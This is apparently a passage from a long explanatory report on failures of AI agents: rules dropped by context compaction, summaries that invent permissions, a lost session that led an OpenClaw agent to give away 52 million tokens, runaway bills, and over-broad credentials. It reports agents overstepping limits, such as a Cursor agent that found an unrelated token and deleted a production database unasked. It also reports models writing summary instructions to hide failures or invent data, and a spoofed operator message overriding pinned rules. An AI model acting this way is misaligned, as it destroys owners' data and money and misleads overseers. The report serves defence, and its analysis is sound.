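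Summaries lost rules even though scores held up. In another benchmark, agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Summaries were missing an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. OpenCode's compaction prompt had included an explicit instruction to keep "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

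The models again differed widely. Across all compactions, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the lowest setting, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five, so the figures for later compactions come mostly from the models that drop the most rules. This may partly explain the steady rise in missing rules from the first compaction to the thirtieth.

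Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent from SWE-chat, a public collection. The sessions contained 269 instructions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A second model, acting as judge, found somewhat more losses overall but the same broad pattern.

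These losses are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues found, partly because the two groups counted different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions describe the product, which the agent needs in the summary to continue the job. Wang and colleagues' definition excluded such instructions. Even among instructions about how to work, the SWE-chat summaries kept about 64%, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' study. Better models and real conversations probably explain much of the remaining gap, but no experiment has varied them separately.

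Even the better result, a 37% loss rate at a single compaction, would be hard for an owner to accept in a rule that protects a mailbox.

### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

In a typical benchmark, the agent works toward one fixed goal without interruption and is graded on the finished product. It saves its code and notes as files, so if a summary leaves out a detail, the agent can find it there and the score barely suffers. But a rule such as "don't use the internet" isn't recorded in those files. Once the summary drops the rule, the agent can't recover it, and breaking it may not lower the score and might even raise it.

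Salle and colleagues recalculated the scores so that any run that broke a rule received zero. The ordinary scores stayed flat as the number of compactions rose, but the recalculated scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because runs with more compactions were also longer, so the agent had more time to break a rule, and there were few violations.

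The researchers then checked whether agents broke a rule more often after a summary had dropped it. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, they broke it in 7 of 24 cases (29%) and 26 of 137 (19%), respectively. Violations were more common after a dropped rule in both datasets, but both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28).

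The coding results differ from Chen's 38% against 0% because Chen ended every episode with a request to do the forbidden thing. In the long coding jobs, a dropped rule usually made no difference because the agent had no occasion to break it before the next compaction. An agent clearing out a mailbox is much closer to Chen's situation, since deleting mail is the obvious next step.

### Summaries that invent permissions

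A summary can also contain a rule or a permission that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models office tasks with a hidden ledger of which actions were allowed. Two AI readers compared the summaries with the ledger. In new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries contained an invented restriction and 0.1% contained an invented permission. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers checked only summaries that a simple filter had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more such cases than the AI readers did.

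Most of the false permissions had a recognisable source. In some cases, a manager had approved an action and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. In others, the agent had treated a remark from somebody with no authority as approval. In an earlier set of tasks, several summaries extended permission to delete one record to other records. If an owner tells an agent "yes, delete those three", a summary could likewise extend that permission to other items.

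To test whether such sentences change behaviour, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and let the agent continue several times, either with the original summary or with harmless filler in place of the false sentence. For invented restrictions, Chu measured whether the agent asked for approval. During development of the experiment, the filler cut these requests from 251 to 151 of 256 runs. In the main test, which Chu specified in advance and ran on new tasks, requests fell only from 126 to 119 of 148, which could well be chance (p = 0.58).

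A follow-up found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027), but the result depended heavily on one model and a few tasks, and Chu does not count it as a replication. A third test, again specified in advance, found another small drop, which was not significant (p = 0.11). One possible reason is that most restrictions in the new tasks arose after the agent had asked for permission to act on the wrong item. Deleting the false sentence still left the agent without the correct one. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, the agent mostly stopped asking.

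The evidence is stronger for invented permissions, which are also more dangerous. In two sets of runs, replacing the false sentence cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, and agents with the full history took none. But Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results, and every case that improved involved gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48 runs.

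Larger models can make similar mistakes. As Willison noted, OpenAI has reported that some of its models wrote instructions to themselves in compaction summaries during training. According to Chu, one model followed task restrictions that an earlier instance of it had made up. OpenAI also found summaries with instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. It flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It says better grading during training lowered the rate.

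Chu made invented restrictions less common by changing one sentence in the system prompt. He replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while the agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This works only if the owner has written down every action that needs approval. Otherwise, the new sentence could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

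### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the compactor to preserve the user's rules. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tried it on the chat histories, where compactors did worst. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most of the rules were still missing.

Chen instead used constraint pinning, in which the framework stores the rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The pinned rule used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation.

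Pinning still worked when Chen added 15 irrelevant rules. It failed when a recent message, falsely attributed to the agent's operator, said that a new policy replaced the pinned rules, and violations rose to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen attributes the failure to the model receiving both the rule and its supposed cancellation as text and being unable to tell reliably who wrote them. A genuine policy change would have to be made another way, such as through a setting that only the owner can edit.

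Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well in a direct comparison, with no violations after compaction. OpenClaw owners can do this without new software, because OpenClaw automatically adds any line in `AGENTS.md` to the system message. But people often give rules in the middle of a conversation, and a person or a program must then recognise the sentence as a rule and store it.

Wang and colleagues built a rule extractor to do this. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's previous reply. If the message contains a standing instruction, the extractor adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the framework attaches to the summary after every compaction. The extractor kept 90% to 95% of the rules in all three kinds of history. On questions that tested whether a model would follow the rule, accuracy rose from about 54% to between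 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds.

The extractor was least reliable for rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before making a change. It kept 88% of these on average and 83% in the chat histories. It could also drop a rule like Yue's "don't action until I tell you to." It is instructed to keep only rules that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases. Yue's rule was attached to a single request about one inbox, so the extractor could reasonably treat it as part of the current task.

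The extractor may also keep rules that the owner has withdrawn. The researchers describe it as adding new rules and skipping duplicates, so if an owner forbids deletions and later allows them, the old ban would apparently stay on the list. The agent would then be too cautious, which is annoying but wouldn't lose any mail. OpenClaw later began keeping a copy of the current request, which avoids having to decide what counts as a rule, though only for that request.

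### Why agents break rules that are still in context

Compaction isn't the only reason agents break rules. Agents in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted mail without permission even after being reminded of the rule. Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in gpt-oss-120b. They gave it uncompacted histories of 100,000 tokens and asked it to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, so guessing would have been right half the time.

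| Where the rule appeared | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| In the first user message of the full history | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| After a summary, just before the question | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The rule was in the model's context in both of the last two rows, but the model followed it far more reliably when the text was short and the rule came last. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. For two smaller models, a rule at the start of a long tool-use history made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, chose correctly 45.7% of the time with the rule and 44.5% without it. Postponing compaction with a bigger context window would not have helped these models follow the rule.

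Models may break prohibitions more often than requirements as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models formatting rules early in a troubleshooting session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its final reports when the session lasted 5 turns, but in only 33% when it lasted 16. It still included a required incident number every time. The longest conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens, well within the model's context window. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule.

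Gamage attributes this to attention, with each new piece of text weakening the influence of the old rules. Another possible explanation is that a model that puts an incident number in every reply creates a new example to copy each time, whereas obeying a ban creates none. The rules also concerned only formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether bans on harmful actions fade at the same rate. Gamage reports that repeating the rules before compliance drops restores it, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that placing a rule last helps.

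Models also break rules before their history grows long. Salle and colleagues found that in 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule in the program-rebuilding benchmark, the agent had not yet compacted its context. The first violation usually came within about 30 steps, while a full run took about 1,400.

Finally, a model has to interpret the rule. Given "Don't delete anything until I approve", it must decide whether "looks good" was an approval, and of which emails. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which examines how rules go missing when a framework assembles the model's context, identifies such decisions as the problem that remains once the rule is preserved. Its own method for preserving rules showed no measured advantage over the simpler combination of repeating the exact rule and having separate software check each action before it runs.

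## Lost session state and mistaken payments

Besides losing rules through compaction, an agent can lose facts, such as how much money it already holds, and then act on a wrong figure. In February 2026, a software error cut off Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent, from its conversation. The agent relearned its habits from old logs and then sent a stranger about 52.4 million cryptocurrency tokens instead of a few hundred dollars' worth.

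### How the agent gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who owned the agent, describes the accident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. For weeks he had let the agent read and write but kept it away from money and strangers. Then he gave it an account on X, access to trading services, and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, dates the wallet to 20 February and reports that Pash told the agent to turn the money into $1 million. Pash writes that he told it to be itself and have fun.

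Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and the fees from each trade. When somebody begged for money in its replies, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent that person the tokens and posted an aloof comment.

One morning Pash found that the agent had been idle for more than six hours. An error had made its conversation unusable, so he started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading their old conversations. Within minutes, he writes, it was behaving as before. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance and found 52 million tokens. According to Pash, it mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

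### Why one bad entry ended the session

Pash saw an error message that a tool name in entry 47 of the conversation "should have at most 200 characters". Tool names are normally a word or two, and Pash doesn't know how this one got so long. He was running an older version of OpenClaw and believes the developers had recently fixed the bug.

A single bad name could block the whole session because every request contains the conversation so far, and the provider checks its format before passing it to the model. Once the stored transcript contains an invalid entry, every later request fails, whatever the owner types. Restarting the program doesn't help because OpenClaw rebuilds the model's context from that same transcript file, which is also how it resumes a conversation after an ordinary crash, such as a power cut.

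Pash tried compacting the conversation by hand and got the same error. Compaction needs a model to read the old messages, and the provider was rejecting them.

The memory flush never ran either, because it starts only when a conversation nears the size limit, and this conversation had failed for an unrelated reason. Triggering a flush after the error would have been too late, because the flush is a model turn that sends the same transcript. The flush would have had to run before the error, for instance after every trade.

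That left the command `/new`, which, according to OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*, starts "a fresh session without compacting".

Another user had run into a similar fault in January. In the support thread *string too long*, the user reports that after they switched models, every message returned the same error. The history contained an 83-character tool-call identifier, which exceeded the 40-character limit. Changing models can also make an old session unusable, because one provider can reject a transcript that another accepts.

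By May 2026, OpenClaw was repairing transcripts before each run, according to its *Transcript hygiene* page. OpenClaw dropped tool calls that had no parameters, rewrote identifiers for providers with strict formats, and kept a backup whenever it changed the stored file. The listed repairs don't include shortening tool names, so it is unclear from the page whether the developers had fixed Pash's exact fault.

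### What each layer of memory keeps

Pash divides OpenClaw's memory into three layers. The first is the conversation, which the framework holds in working memory and in the transcript file. The second is the workspace files, which contain the agent's persona, instructions and notes. The third is a search index over those files, which lets the agent find a note by its meaning without knowing the filename.

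| Layer | After compaction | After the provider rejects the transcript | After `/new` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in the model's context | A summary and the latest messages | Nothing reaches the model | Empty |
| Workspace files | Unchanged | Unchanged on disk, but the model can't read them | Loaded into the new session |
| Search index | Still covers the notes | Still on disk, but the agent can't use it | Available again |

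After the reset, the agent still had its personality, tool descriptions and notes, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens. The agent had learned about the gift during the conversation and never recorded it. Pash suggests this was because it didn't seem like something to write down. The search index couldn't supply this fact either, since it covers only the notes.

The old transcript was still on disk. The framework could no longer send it to the model as a conversation, but the agent could open it as text, and Pash says it did so with an add-on for reading session logs. Those logs probably contained earlier balance checks, but the agent recovered only its routine of buying tokens and giving them away. Pash doesn't say how much of the log the agent read. An agent trying to resume a routine has more reason to look for examples of it than for a balance from several days earlier.

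This partial recovery was more dangerous than a complete loss of memory. An agent with no memory of its routine would have had no reason to send tokens to a stranger. Lobstar Wilde resumed making payments without accounting for the tokens it held before its latest purchase, which made up most of its balance.

Writing the balance in a workspace file would have helped that morning, but it is a poor general solution because every trade or deposit by a stranger makes the note out of date. The wallet always had the correct balance, and the agent could have checked it before buying.

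### A misread balance or a misplaced decimal point

News reports carried a different explanation. ForkLog cites an X user called Branch, who suggested the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a "raw" response from a trading service and sent 52.439 million. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* presents the thousandfold error as fact. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated incident summary, says only that the agent misinterpreted the request.

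Software can easily get a Solana amount wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000. The blockchain stores amounts as whole numbers of very small units, and software divides by a power of ten to get the familiar figure. The error occurs when software applies SOL's nine decimal places to one of the many Solana tokens that have six.

The table gives the token price implied by each reported valuation of the 52.439 million tokens, which allows a rough check of both explanations.

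| Reported value of the gift | Price per token | Tokens $300 would buy | Value of 52,439 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $0.0048 | 63,000 | $250 |
| $441,000 | $0.0084 | 36,000 | $441 |
| $450,000 | $0.0086 | 35,000 | $450 |

The decimal explanation fits these prices well. The user asked for about $320, and 52,439 tokens would have been worth between $250 and $450.

Pash's explanation requires a stranger mistake. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost less than a thousandth of a cent, roughly 800 to 1,500 times less than the market price. The purchase increased the balance by only about 0.1%. The agent had just made a trade at the market price, so it probably had the information to notice that something was wrong.

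The decimal explanation doesn't account for the empty wallet, because multiplying an intended payment by 1,000 would produce the exact balance only by coincidence. Neither report explains where the figure of 52,439 came from, and anyone could get it by dividing the amount sent by 1,000. Pash's account, that the agent mistook its balance for its purchase, would explain why it sent the whole balance.

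The two explanations can also be combined. The agent could have misread its balance of 52.439 million tokens as 52,439. That would have looked like about $300 worth, the amount it had just bought, so it could have told the wallet to send everything. Lost memory would still matter, because an agent that remembered holding 52 million tokens should have found the small balance suspicious. The new session could also have caused the unit error, if the agent had worked out the correct units earlier and lost that knowledge with the old conversation.

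Pash's account is the better supported of the two because it explains why the agent sent everything, and because the agent had apparently made similar gifts before the reset without emptying the wallet. But it is still one owner's reconstruction, and his post includes no log of the new session. The blockchain records the amounts but not the agent's reasons for sending them. The agent's own statement on X is little help, because it said it had tried to send "four dollars" when the request was for 4 SOL. HODL FM reports that some users suspected a publicity stunt, but no public evidence confirms this.

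### What the tokens were worth

The recipient sold all the tokens about fifteen minutes later for roughly $40,000, according to HODL FM. This was 16% of the lowest reported valuation, $250,000. Such valuations multiply the number of tokens by the latest market price, which may come from small trades. The agent had sent about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, far more than buyers wanted at that price, so the sale drove the price down.

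The price then rose well above its earlier level as the story spread. By the time ForkLog reported on it, the same tokens had a market value of $440,000. The highest loss figures therefore seem to use a price that the accident had helped to raise.

The tokens had been a gift to the agent, so Pash spent only the $300 or so for the purchase. He also lost the chance to sell the rest, which might have raised about $40,000 in a quick sale and perhaps more in a slow one. He writes that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, partly because the publicity had brought in trading fees. An owner whose agent made the same mistake with dollars or SOL would have lost close to the full amount, with no surge of fees to offset the loss.

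### The mistake in newer models

Later in 2026, Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University, a separate group from the compaction researchers, tried to reproduce the accident in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). They gave agents a simulated wallet and a token amount in the wrong unit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna made no overpayments in 60 sessions, and the other four current models made none in three sessions each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did make the mistake, and the researchers conclude that current models no longer do.

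The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional failures. With no overpayments in 60 sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6%. Even at a much lower rate, an agent that makes several payments a day could soon make its first serious mistake.

The experiment also tested only the decimal explanation, using a confusing unit as the hazard. The study does not describe a lost session or a forgotten holding. If Pash is right, the 60 clean sessions are weak evidence about whether a current model would repeat his accident. Testing his explanation would require a wallet with an old holding and logs of earlier gifts, and only some of the agents would be told about the holding.

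### Checks before a payment

The simplest missing check was to read the balance before the purchase as well as after it:

amount bought = balance after − balance before

If Lobstar Wilde's wallet held 52.38 million tokens before the purchase and 52.44 million after it, the agent had bought 60,000. The agent had only the second number and in effect treated the whole balance as newly bought. An agent can forget to subtract the earlier balance, so it is safer for the buying tool to report how many tokens it bought.

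A payment tool could address the decimal error by rejecting any amount unless the agent states whether it is in tokens, dollars or the blockchain's smallest units. That wouldn't have prevented the mistake Pash describes, in which the agent had the right number of tokens but was wrong about where they came from.

A spending cap protects against both errors because it blocks a payment that is too large, whatever the cause. The owner has to set it in the wallet or in software between the agent and the wallet, not in a workspace file. A cap of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer, which was worth at least $250,000.

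The cap must also cover everything in the wallet. Pash had limited his risk by depositing only $50,000, but strangers then added tokens worth several times as much. A cap on SOL alone would not have stopped the LOBSTAR transfer. A cap on single payments also needs a daily limit, or an agent could spend any amount through small payments.

Wang and colleagues tested caps together with other checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions and credentials with narrower permissions. With these checks, agents across five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%). When the researchers changed the form of the action to get around a check, the figure rose to 98 of 352 (28%). The results support enforcing limits outside the model, but they don't show how well a cap works alone because the researchers didn't report separate results for caps.

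The owner could also require confirmation for payments above a threshold. Pash wanted the agent to give away small sums unattended, and a threshold of $1,000 would have allowed this while stopping the transfer of 52 million tokens. The software should generate the confirmation request from the actual transaction, with the number of tokens, their market value and their share of the wallet. If the agent had written the request, it might have asked Pash to approve a $300 gift, because the agent had mistaken the payment for one.

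### Bills that grow while nobody is watching

An agent can also lose its owner's money without making a payment. Model providers charge for every token in a request, so even a trivial question is expensive at the end of a long session.

OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat created a steady cost. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* describes an owner whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens at each heartbeat, costing about $0.75. About 25 heartbeats in one night cost $18.75, mostly to check whether it was daytime. Running every half hour, the heartbeat would cost about $250 a week. The report relies on the owner's post on X, but the arithmetic is consistent and the mechanism matches OpenClaw's design at the time.

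In a loop that does real work, each tool call also makes the next request longer. If the context starts at C tokens and grows by d tokens per call, then n calls send a total of

nC + d · n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, 50 calls send a total of 2.95 million tokens and 100 calls send 10.9 million. At the heartbeat's price of $6.25 per million tokens, the calls cost about $18 and $68, respectively. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the bill, until compaction shortens the context. Discounts for repeated text can lower these costs.

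Ordinary use can also be expensive. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw owner reports spending more than $400 on Claude in a week and blames the large context included in each new session and the extra agents the system starts in parallel.

A long-running loop can still use few tokens. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on a two-week study in which twenty researchers tested agents with email, chat and shell access. In one experiment, according to The Decoder, the researchers told two agents to relay messages to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, half as many as a single heartbeat in the case above.

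Cloud computing bills can grow much faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May. It doesn't name the agent's framework, so the case is a comparison, not evidence about OpenClaw. The operator gave the agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. Observers estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, and described them in a template.

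It then applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time. Many cloud tools can check whether a resource already exists and leave it alone, so repeating a command is harmless. Without that protection, an agent that retries a step pays for it again. A payment tool has the same weakness if it can't distinguish a retry from a second payment.

The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) notes that the bill and the machine specifications come from the agent's statements, and that an impersonator may have written some of the messages attributed to the operator. The engineer who documented the case also withdrew the word "bankrupted" as an exaggeration.

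Owners can be late to discover such a bill because AWS budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, InfoQ explains. An alert can therefore arrive after a full day of spending. AWS logs the creation of a machine within minutes, so an alert based on that log gives the owner a chance to intervene. A rule that forbids large machines prevents the expense altogether. For model bills, Notebookcheck recommends a hard spending limit at the provider, which stops the charges even if the owner is asleep, though it can also cut the agent off halfway through a task.

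## Credentials that permit more than the task needs

A spending cap enforced by the wallet works even when the model has misread its balance. Credentials can also limit deletions and outgoing messages, but the mail tool that OpenClaw used in January 2026 requested nearly every permission Gmail offers. That April, a commercial coding agent found a token created for managing web domains and used it to delete a company's production database.

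### What a token proves and what a scope limits

A service such as Gmail can't directly identify who sent a request, so it checks the credential that came with it. A password shows that the sender knows the account's secret. An API key or token is a long string that the service issued earlier, and most services accept it from anyone who presents it. It proves that somebody once authorised its holder to act for an account, but not that the owner wants the present request.

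A password usually gives access to the whole account. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, lets the owner give a program only certain permissions. The owner signs in on the service's own page, then reviews and approves the permissions the program requests, and the program receives a token limited to those permissions. Auth0, a company that sells login software, compares this to letting a phone app use the camera but not the microphone. Each permission is called a scope, which Google defines as a string that names the application, the kind of data and the level of access. For example, `gmail.readonly` covers viewing mail, and `gmail.send` covers sending it.

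An agent on its owner's computer can use more than the tokens its owner gave it, because its shell commands normally have the owner's access to files and logged-in programs. If R is the set of credentials within the agent's reach, and P(c) is the set of actions that credential c permits, then the agent can perform

P(agent) = ⋃ P(c), taken over every c in R.

A forgotten key in an old project folder enlarges that set as much as a key the owner deliberately provided. Steinberger's prototype reportedly found such a key, for OpenAI, in Marrakesh.

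Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In the notation above, P(agent) should contain only the actions that the job requires.

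The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A backup program does the same job every night, so its author can list the permissions it needs. An OpenClaw owner may want an inbox summary today and a flight booking tomorrow, so it is easier to start by granting every permission a later request might need.

### Where OpenClaw kept its keys

OpenClaw needs a key for the model provider, a login for each chat channel and a token for its own gateway. In January 2026 it kept all of these in a hidden folder in the owner's home directory. According to GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* (2026), the gateway token was in the main configuration file, the WhatsApp and Telegram credentials were in a separate folder, and the OpenAI and Anthropic keys were in `auth-profiles.json`. The workspace could hold more keys, because session logs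 record whatever an owner pastes into the chat and whatever a tool returns.

OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*, a review from the few days when the project was called Moltbot, reported that the files were unencrypted. It also found that a key deleted in the interface could remain in any of five rotating backups of the configuration file, so an owner who wants to retire a key has to revoke it at the service that issued it. Steinberger replied to the report with "This is a tech preview. A hobby", and invited the company to contribute a fix.

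OX Security was mainly worried about malicious software that collects such files, but the agent's own file and shell tools can also open them, as OpenClaw acknowledges in its documentation on secrets. Owners can replace many stored keys with "SecretRefs", pointers that make the framework fetch a key at startup from an environment variable, another file or a password manager. But SecretRefs are optional, and OpenClaw warns that they are "not a process-isolation boundary". The agent can still read a copy of the key left in an old backup or settings file.

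OpenClaw still stored credentials in `auth-profiles.json` in May. Later versions moved them into SQLite databases, according to OpenClaw's *OAuth*. An agent is less likely to find a key by accident in a database than in a text file, but the database is still a file in the owner's home folder that a shell command can open.

OpenClaw's access to Gmail worked differently. *gog* (2025), a set of instructions in OpenClaw's repository, directs the model to use gog, a command-line program for Google's services that Steinberger also wrote. According to *gogcli* (2026), the manual for the version of 15 January, gog stores its tokens in the operating system's keychain. This protects the tokens from someone who copies the disk, but it doesn't restrict the agent, which can run gog and have it fetch the token.

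### The rights needed to suggest a deletion

Suppose an owner wants an agent to read a mailbox and suggest what to delete. The agent needs each message's sender, subject and date, and the text of some messages. Google's documented scopes compare with those needs as follows.

| Gmail scope | See senders and subjects | Read message text | Send mail | Move mail to trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
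| `gmail.metadata` | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `mail.google.com` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The permission in the second row is enough for the task. In January, gog requested the one in the fourth row by default, along with permission to change mail settings and filters. Unless the owner named particular services, it also requested access to the calendar, files and contacts. Google tells developers to request `mail.google.com` only if their program has to delete mail immediately and permanently, bypassing the trash.

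If compaction removes the owner's instruction to wait, as probably happened to Yue, the model may then issue gog's batch command to delete every message that matches a search. Google carries out the request if the model is using the default token, but rejects it with a 403 error for insufficient scopes if the token is read-only. Google keeps the record of what the token permits, so compaction on the owner's computer cannot remove it.

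A read-only token protects the mailbox only if the agent has no other access to it. If the owner is signed in to Gmail in the browser the agent controls, the agent can delete mail there with the owner's full rights.

Gmail's scopes also combine permissions that an owner might want to grant separately. An agent needs `gmail.modify` to archive or label a message, but that scope also lets it send mail and move the whole inbox to the trash. The `gmail.compose` scope covers both writing drafts and sending them, and no general Gmail scope allows drafting alone.

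The defaults improved during the year. By version 0.39.0, of 3 September, gog requested `gmail.modify` instead of `mail.google.com`, according to OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), so an agent with the default token could no longer bypass the trash when deleting mail. The new default also included a scope for sensitive settings, such as who else can manage the mailbox, though Google restricts that scope to administrators of managed Workspace accounts. Owners could now choose a token that allows only sending, or one that allows reading and sending but not reorganising the mailbox.

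The same version has a `--readonly` option for individual commands, but an agent that writes its own commands can leave it out. An agent can't get around a token with read-only scopes this way, or a copy of gog with the restrictions built into the program, which the project also supports.

### What reviews and internet scans found

In the most systematic review of OpenClaw's weaknesses, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Toronto classified 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues and counted 521 weaknesses in them. Access-control failures were the largest group, with 184 (35.3%), and poor protection of keys and passwords accounted for another 35 (6.7%). The access-control group includes unprotected gateways and weak logins as well as excessive permissions, and the researchers treat the posts as reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities.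 The figure therefore measures what users and developers raised, not the share of harm that over-privileged credentials caused.

The researchers also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments. The most common advice, at 27%, was to limit access. One user recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody else can review before accepting.

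Some owners made their gateways reachable from the public internet, where an intruder could use every credential the agent held. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January, though most still asked visitors for a token. The widely repeated figure of 40,214 comes from SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, which identified installations by the small icon on their web pages. That figure isn't a count of separate machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the instances shared 28,663 internet addresses.

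SecurityScorecard blames the exposure on a default that opened the gateway to all networks. Censys and OpenClaw's own documentation both describe a default that accepts only local connections, so many of these owners had probably changed the setting or used a hosting template that did. Exposure continued after the first warnings. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites a Censys count of 63,070 live installations on 31 March, well below the February peak.

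GitGuardian searched public code repositories with "clawdbot" or "moltbot" in their names and found 181 different keys and passwords, 65 of them still valid. One token opened the entire internal documentation of a healthcare company. Another credential gave full control of a financial technology company's server cluster, which was hosting a Moltbot agent. Narrower permissions would have made both leaks much less serious.

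### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. It was using a commercial coding agent, Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not OpenClaw. The main source for what the agent did is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched the machine and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

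Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, through Railway's command-line program. But the token also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control an account. The agent sent the token in a web request with one instruction, `volumeDelete`, and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway checked that the token was valid and ran the instruction.

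The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups. Crane found in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but, like the apology from Yue's agent, it is weak evidence of what led to the command. One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user requested them. The deletion request went to a hosting company's API, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though its purpose clearly did. When a rule lists forbidden commands, the model has to work out what else the rule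 should cover. A token without deletion rights would have blocked this request even if nobody had foreseen it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars at businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct three months of reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

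### How Railway recovered the data

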